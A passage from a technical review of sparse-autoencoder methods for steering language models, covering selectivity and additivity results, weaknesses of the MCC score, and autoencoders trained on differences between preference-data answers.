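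| Model and training correlation | Autoencoder | Independence | Selectivity | Highest selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 0.1 | ReLU | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| | TopK | 0.60 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| | SSAE | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Pythia, 0.9 | ReLU | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| | TopK | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| | SSAE | 0.37 | 0.50 | 1.29 |
| Gemma, 0.1 | ReLU | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| | TopK | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
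| | SSAE | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Gemma, 0.9 | ReLU | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| | TopK | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| | SSAE | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.83 |

Steering generally moved the intended value in the right direction, but the side effects were large. At a selectivity of 0.29, the changes to the other values add up to 3.4 times the intended change. For a science latent, this total is spread over seven other values, so each changes by about half as much as the intended value on average.

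The TopK SAEs had higher mean selectivity than the SSAEs in all four conditions, even though they were not trained on pairs. The SSAEs had the most selective latent in two of the conditions, so some of their columns worked well. This ranking is not very secure, because the paper reports no spread between training runs. The TopK score for Pythia also differed between the two correlations (0.84 and 0.53), a difference as large as many of those between methods. Higher correlation had no consistent effect.

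The difference in layers affects what the scores mean. The probes use activations from the final layer, where the researchers trained the SSAEs. If they also steered there, no later layer processes the change. In that case, steering with decoder column dᵢ changes the probe's score for value j by a multiple of wⱼ·dᵢ, where wⱼ is the probe's weights for that value. The multiple is the same for every j, so it cancels in the selectivity ratio. The SSAEs' low selectivity must then come from the decoder columns or the probes, not from later layers or from steering too strongly. With the other autoencoders, the change passes through half the network before it reaches the probes, so the later layers may have caused some of the side effects.

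A decoder column may mix yes/no concepts that usually change together because the mixed solution is sparser, but this does not explain mixing at a correlation of 0.1, where the concepts are nearly independent. The grammar may also contribute, because it chooses words to fit several concepts at once. For example, "malevolent" suggests both fantasy and negative sentiment, so a latent that responds to such words could carry both.

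Mueller and colleagues note that their sentences are far less varied than the usual SAE training text, and that they studied only four concepts, all categorical. These limits should have made the task easier for every method, so the poor selectivity is more informative than the good identification scores, which may not carry over to text where thousands of concepts vary.

### Additive effects

Steering with the science latent might disturb sentiment because the two latents interact somewhere in the network. To test this, Mueller and colleagues steered with each latent separately, added the two effects, and compared the sum with the effect of steering with both at once. They call two latents disjoint if

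effect of both = effect of the first + effect of the second

They tried strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum activation. The sums predicted the combined effects almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for every autoencoder and condition. (R² is the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for.)

Effects can be additive without being selective. Suppose one latent raises science by 4 and positive sentiment by 3, and another raises science by 2 and positive sentiment by 4. If steering with both raises science by 6 and positive sentiment by 7, the effects add exactly, even though each latent changes both concepts. Additivity makes these side effects predictable but does not reduce them.

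Mueller and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that the latents occupy separate parts of the activation space, but additivity can't show this. Two latents with exactly the same direction would also pass the test in a linear system, since adding a vector twice has twice the effect of adding it once. For SSAEs, the effects had to be additive if the researchers steered at the final layer and measured the change with a linear probe at the same layer. The result is more informative for the other autoencoders, because the layers between the middle and the end of the network are not linear.

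### Detecting a concept and controlling it

The researchers chose latents by how well they detected a concept in the input, but these latents may not control the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to particular tokens in the text, from output features, which make the model produce particular tokens, and define a score for each role.

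Both scores start from a list of the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder column would promote most if the model converted it directly into a prediction. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, the researchers run the model on the neutral opening "In my experience," and greatly increase the latent. They then take the listed token that the model ranks highest and compute

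(1 − r/|V|) p

where r is the token's rank, |V| is the size of the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is this number minus its value without steering. A score near 1 means that increasing the latent makes the model almost certain to produce a token from the list.

A latent for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering weakly with it had no useful effect, and steering strongly made the model repeat the word "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

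Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. Few scored high as both input and output features. Latents in the first half of the network tended to be input features, and those in the last third tended to be output features. Around the middle, both scores were usually low. Mueller and colleagues trained their ordinary SAEs at this middle depth and their SSAEs at the final layer. The TopK SAEs were more selective, even though Arad and colleagues' results suggest that the SSAEs should have had an advantage in steering.

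Removing latents with low output scores improved steering on AxBench. With Gemma 2 9B, the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, but that figure compares their results with the lower SAE scores in the original benchmark. The filter also makes the comparison with other methods uneven, because removing a latent removes its concept from the average, and the remaining concepts are probably easier.

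Mueller and colleagues tested whether choosing latents by their effect would prevent side effects. They calculated how strongly the final probe's score for a value depended on each latent, multiplied this by the latent's activation, and chose the latent with the highest average product. Steering with these latents had much larger effects, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower. This method selects for a large effect on the target but doesn't exclude latents that also affect other concepts. The distinction between input and output features can therefore explain why some latents steer weakly, but not why strong ones have side effects.

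Using several latents for one concept might improve steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that steering was suboptimal across several methods and tasks when only the latents with the highest statistical scores were chosen. Latents with directions similar to a probe's tended to steer about equally well, so the paper suggests adding latents that represent other parts of a split concept. Mueller and colleagues steered with only one latent per value and did not test whether a group of SSAE latents would be more selective.

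### The MCC as a guide to steering

The MCC has weaknesses besides failing to predict selectivity. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested the MCC on artificial latents whose exact relationship to the true concepts was known. Of the 62 papers it reviewed on recovering hidden factors, 25 used the MCC, more than used any other score. Three of the researchers, including Joshi and Sridhar, also worked on the random-pairs study.

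Correlation between concepts can raise the MCC even if the latents stay equally mixed. For example, two concepts c₁ and c₂ might have equal variance, with latents 2c₁ + c₂ and c₁ + 2c₂. If the concepts are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 0.89 with its best-matching latent. If the correlation between the concepts is 0.9, this rises to 0.99. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues prove that the MCC of such mixed latents approaches 1 as the correlation between the concepts approaches 1.

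Having many latents and few examples also raises the MCC, because some latents will match a concept by chance. The expected score for random latents is roughly

√(2 log m / n)

or higher, where m is the number of latents and n is the number of examples. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues consider the MCC unreliable once m exceeds about a tenth of n. In one test with half as many latents as examples, pure noise scored 0.83. The word lists in the first SSAE tests were far beyond this limit. With Gemma's 2,304 latents and 150 words, the formula gives 0.32 for latents that contain no information.

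Feature splitting has the opposite effect. When the researchers split each concept across two latents, the MCC was about 0.85, even though the concept was still fully recoverable from them. With ten latents per concept, the MCC fell to about 0.65. A low MCC can therefore mean that the latents mix concepts, miss them, or only split each one.

The study of random pairs avoided two of these problems. Its test sentences were uncorrelated, and the researchers chose each latent on training data before scoring it on the test sentences, so chance matches should not have raised the scores. They also used an autoencoder with random weights as a baseline. A badly measured MCC is therefore unlikely to explain their finding that good correlations don't guarantee selective steering.

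The disentanglement scores are more doubtful. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues found that the disentanglement score of linearly mixed latents rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as they increased the number of latents per concept from 1.5 to 10, even though every latent still mixed concepts. The autoencoders trained on random pairs had many more latents than there were concepts, so some of their high disentanglement may have come from the extra latents. It is hard to say how much, because the analysis does not cover categorical concepts.

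To learn whether a decoder column changes only one concept, a researcher has to steer with it and measure the other concepts, because even a perfect measure of correlation would not test the columns. *SwordBench* (2026) supports this for image models. In its tests, standard classification scores poorly predicted how entangled concepts were and how much steering damaged other properties, and measures computed from the vectors alone failed to predict steering results.

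### Difference vectors from natural text

No published study appears to have trained SSAEs on uniformly random pairs of ordinary text. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It trained a small autoencoder on difference vectors from natural text, but matched the activations first. It used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, at layers halfway and three quarters of the way through each model.

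The method starts with two labelled collections, such as biomedical questions and general instructions, or unsafe and safe responses. For each token's activation in the first collection, it finds the most similar activation in a batch from the second and subtracts it. This matching is meant to cancel the token's own contribution and leave the difference in context. The method needs a label for each collection but no hand-built pairs. Subtracting similar activations also cancels much more than subtracting random ones would.

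The autoencoder had only 16 latents, with an average of four active per difference vector. Unlike those of an SSAE, its latents could not be negative. Its decoder had no constant term, so every difference vector was reconstructed from the 16 directions alone. From the biomedical data, the autoencoder learned separate directions for topics such as cell signalling, medical treatment and research findings.

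To measure whether a direction had a consistent effect, Hiramatsu and colleagues steered the model's answers to 128 instructions and had a language model name the concept that steering had added to each answer. They calculated how similar these names were. In seven of eight settings, the names were more similar on average for the learned directions than for the mean difference. In Llama at the earlier layer, for instance, the average similarity on the biomedical data was 0.46 for the learned directions and 0.18 for the mean difference.

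These averages include only the two to seven directions per setting that passed a filter, in which language models judged whether each direction was relevant, distinct and well described. The researchers also applied this filter to randomly chosen individual difference vectors and found that it accounted for part of the improvement. In most settings, however, the autoencoder still gave more usable directions and more consistent effects.

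Sparsity may not be necessary for this kind of consistency. The researchers replaced the autoencoder with singular value decomposition, which here works like PCA without subtracting the mean, and got higher average scores in five of the eight settings. But the two methods found different concepts. With more directions, the autoencoder produced more and finer concepts, while the decomposition produced only slightly more, and they were no finer.

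The experiment had no known true concepts to check the directions against, and language models both described the directions and judged them. It also measured how consistent a direction's effect was, rather than how selective. A direction that always made the text more medical and more formal could have a very consistent effect, but the language model might name only the medical part.

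## Differences between two answers to the same prompt

To train a chatbot, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer, but usually not why. The pairs in this preference data are neither curated nor random.

### What a shared prompt cancels

A small calculation shows how much a shared prompt can help. Suppose a collection of answers covers 2,000 subjects, such as hotels or tax law, and 20 concepts of manner, such as using a list or refusing. Each prompt involves 10 subjects on average, and every answer covers exactly the subjects of its prompt. Each manner concept appears in 10% of answers. If all of these occur independently, a concept present in a fraction p of texts will be in exactly one text of a random pair with probability 2p(1 − p).

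| | Random pairs | Same-prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts that vary somewhere in the data | 2,020 | 20 |
| Subjects that change in an average pair | 19.9 | 0 |
| Manner concepts that change in an average pair | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Manner as a share of all changes | 15% | 100% |

Using the same prompt for both answers removes all the changes of subject without anyone having to name a concept. It also reduces the number of concepts that vary. The SSAE guarantee requires that this number not exceed the number of entries in a vector. With vectors of 1,536 entries, the same-prompt pairs would meet this requirement, but the random pairs would not.

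Real answers also differ in the subjects they mention. If the prompt asks for a holiday idea, one answer might recommend Lisbon and the other a hiking trip. If each answer added two subjects that the other lacked, 7.6 concepts would change per pair instead of 3.6. Over a large dataset, almost any subject would then change in some pair, but each would change rarely.

### From differences to described features

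In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on differences between answers in seven preference datasets. They used text embeddings rather than a chatbot's activations. An OpenAI model converted each answer, without its prompt, into 1,536 numbers representing the whole text. The researchers then randomly labeled the two answers A and B and subtracted B's embedding from A's.

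The researchers trained a separate 32-latent autoencoder for each dataset, with an average of four latents active per pair. A latent is positive when answer A has more of the feature and negative when answer B does. Autoencoders without negative latents tended to learn each concept twice, once for each answer.

To describe a latent, the researchers gave GPT-5 five pairs in which the latent was strongly active and asked what distinguished the answers. They repeated this with different examples to get five candidate descriptions. For each candidate, a smaller model judged which answer in each of 300 other pairs fitted the description better. The researchers kept the candidate whose judgements correlated best with the latent's values, and dropped the latent if the correlation was not statistically significant. Of the 224 latents across the seven datasets, 160 passed.

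The human choices enter only at the last step, a logistic regression for each latent:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here σ converts any number into a probability, z is the value of the latent, and ℓ is the difference in word count. If β is clearly above or below zero, the feature predicts people's choices even between answers of equal length. This was true of 98 of the 160 features, though the regression can't show that a feature caused the choice.

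Movva and colleagues also tried principal components in place of the autoencoder. An average of 19.6 of the 32 latents had reliable descriptions, compared with 4.9 of 32 principal components. The test probably favoured the autoencoder, because the researchers checked descriptions only on pairs where the feature was not zero. A latent is zero in most pairs, so this leaves the pairs where it is clearly present, whereas a principal component is almost never exactly zero and was also tested on many pairs where it hardly matters. This can't be the whole explanation, because single entries of the embedding are also rarely zero, yet 12.7 of the 32 with the highest variance had reliable descriptions.

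The latents kept much of the information about people's choices. On five of the datasets, predictions from the latents had an average AUC of 0.672, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A reward model, which is a language model trained directly to predict the choices, scored 0.766. The latents' improvement over guessing was 67% as large as the reward model's and 84% as large as that of a regression on the full embeddings. The percentage relative to the reward model ranged from 93% on LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, to 30% on HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic.

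Some annotators also explained why they chose an answer. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, a language model judged that the explanation matched at least one of the pair's four active features. With four randomly chosen inactive features instead, the rate was 33.3%, which means that many of the features are general enough to match by chance.

### Unexpected preferences

The table shows some of the features that predicted people's choices. For two answers of equal length, the last column compares an answer's predicted chance of being chosen when it has more of the feature than the other answer with its chance when it has less.

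| Dataset | Feature | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Community Alignment | uses prose instead of lists | −48 |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | gives no opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 |

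Because the order of the answers is random, a change of −31 points means the refusing answer wins about 35% of the time. In the LMArena pairs where this feature was strongest, one answer typically correctly refused a toxic request and the other complied, and users mostly chose the answer that complied.

Annotators may have disfavoured answers that mention sustainability because, as Movva and colleagues found, those answers often raised it where it was irrelevant. One answer to a question about outfits for a formal event, for example, recommended renting or buying second-hand to protect the environment. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. In these pairs, the answer that mentions sustainability also tends to be the one that strays from the question, so a reward model could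 learn to penalise the topic even where it matters.

### Relabelling the data

Movva and colleagues used the refusal feature to change what a reward model learned. They took the LMArena pairs in which the feature was strongest, swapped the preferred and rejected answers, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on the result. When trained without swaps, the model scored 8.9% on the safety part of the benchmark RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%. When trained with 1,000 swaps, it scored 46.2%, a gain of 37 percentage points that the paper reports as "+37%". Scores for other abilities, such as maths and following instructions, did not change significantly.

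The same swaps changed LMArena's ranking of chatbots. Of 30 models, 16 gained or lost at least 50 rating points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

These experiments show that the latent picks out pairs that affect training. Movva and colleagues call this steering, but they changed the training labels rather than adding a vector to a model's activations. They also did not compare the latent with a simpler way of finding the same pairs, such as a refusal classifier.

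### How the collection of answers limits what pairs can show

The difference between two answers to the same prompt leaves out everything they have in common, including concepts that a researcher may want to find. If both answers always flatter the user, no analysis of their differences can reveal flattery. The way researchers collect answers is therefore a form of curation, even if unintended.

The datasets PRISM and Community Alignment show how large this effect can be. In both, people were asked to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models, with settings that made the wording more random. Community Alignment used a single model, prompted to write four answers reflecting diverse values. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's answers differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage, while Community Alignment's differed in content, such as whether they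 recommended cheap or environmentally friendly options. Several features found in PRISM relate to refusal, but none in the published list for Community Alignment do.

Subtracting one answer from the other can also fail to remove the prompt's subject when only one answer discusses it. One PRISM feature, for example, is "directly addresses abortion prompt with substantive info". If one answer to a question about abortion discusses the topic and the other declines to, the difference vector contains both the topic and the refusal.

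Using several models can also merge concepts, because each model has many habits. Suppose one model uses lists and hedges its claims, and another does neither. Every pair with one answer from each model then differs in both habits, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can represent them with a single latent. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured such habits in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* by counting how often the latents of an ordinary SAE appeared in different models' answers to the same prompts. They then used a language model to check the largest differences. Grok-4 invited further interaction 46 percentage points more often than the models they compared it with, and clarified ambiguities 20 points more often.

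Reward models pick up these habits. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, compared reward models trained with and without particular pairs. In the PRISM dataset, the identity of the models that wrote the answers was one of the strongest influences on what the reward models memorised. Using answers from a single model avoids this but makes the differences subtler. When Verhoeven and colleagues trained autoencoders like Movva and colleagues' on PRISM and Community Alignment, they had more trouble telling features apart in Community Alignment, probably because one model wrote all its answers.

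Pairs can also be chosen based on the preferences themselves. For the Reddit data, Movva and colleagues kept only pairs in which the preferred comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. This makes the preferences clearer but removes close comparisons, in which different features may have mattered.

### From embeddings to steering vectors

A researcher can't steer a chatbot with the decoder columns of Movva and colleagues' autoencoder, because the entries of a text embedding don't correspond to those of the chatbot's activations. The latents could still help find a steering vector. A researcher could select the pairs in which the refusal latent is strongest, run the chatbot on both answers in each pair, and average the activation differences. This would produce curated pairs from uncurated ones without anyone choosing the concept in advance, but Movva and colleagues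 did not try it.

Such a vector would probably also capture brevity and apology, since refusals tend to be short and apologetic and averaging would not remove this imbalance. Movva and colleagues dealt with a similar overlap in their regressions. LMArena users disliked both refusals and answers that avoided sexual descriptions, and the second preference could have merely reflected the first. The effect remained after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal (8.8% of the data), so the two preferences are at least partly separate. Similar filtering could help separate two steering vectors.

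Two free-text answers usually differ in length and wording, so their activations cannot be matched token by token. Hundia and colleagues, who build steering vectors from such answers, therefore combine the activations over all the tokens of each answer before subtracting. Combining them could dilute a feature that appears in only a few words, such as a refusal in the opening sentence.

Subtraction also matters less for some methods than for others. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) trained linear probes to predict which of two replies a person preferred. If a probe has weights w and the replies have activations h_A and h_B, then

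w·(h_A − h_B) = w·h_A − w·h_B

so scoring the difference is the same as scoring each reply and subtracting. Probes trained on differences and on single replies ranked new pairs almost equally well, and a linear probe chose the preferred reply about 61% of the time. With labels, a linear probe can learn to ignore the topic. An unlabelled method has no such guidance, so it gains more from the cancellation.

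Several studies from 2026 come close to training a dictionary on same-prompt activation differences and steering with it. Verhoeven and colleagues used differences between a language model's own representations of two answers, including the prompt, but did not test steering. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) looks for groups of ordinary SAE features that separate preferred from rejected answers, to predict what a model will learn from training on them. *DSPA* (2026) uses preference pairs for steering, but with a ready-made SAE rather than one trained on differences. It learns which features to change for each kind of prompt. Joshi and colleagues tested SSAEs on some pairs of answers to the same question, but most of those pairs came from benchmarks built around a named contrast.

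Hiramatsu and colleagues took their safe and unsafe answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a preference dataset that Movva and colleagues also analysed, but did not pair them by prompt. They passed the overall mean difference for each dataset through their autoencoders. Each one activated 9 to 14 of the 16 latents, and the reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the originals. A single average difference between preferred and rejected answers could well be a similar mixture of latents.

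In one model, Hiramatsu and colleagues obtained 7 usable directions from the safety data with 16 latents and 33 with 128 latents. Movva and colleagues likewise found 24 distinct, reliably described features in Community Alignment with 32 latents and 72 with 128. The larger autoencoders did not improve predictions of people's choices, so the extra features mostly added detail that was irrelevant to those choices or already captured by the smaller autoencoders.
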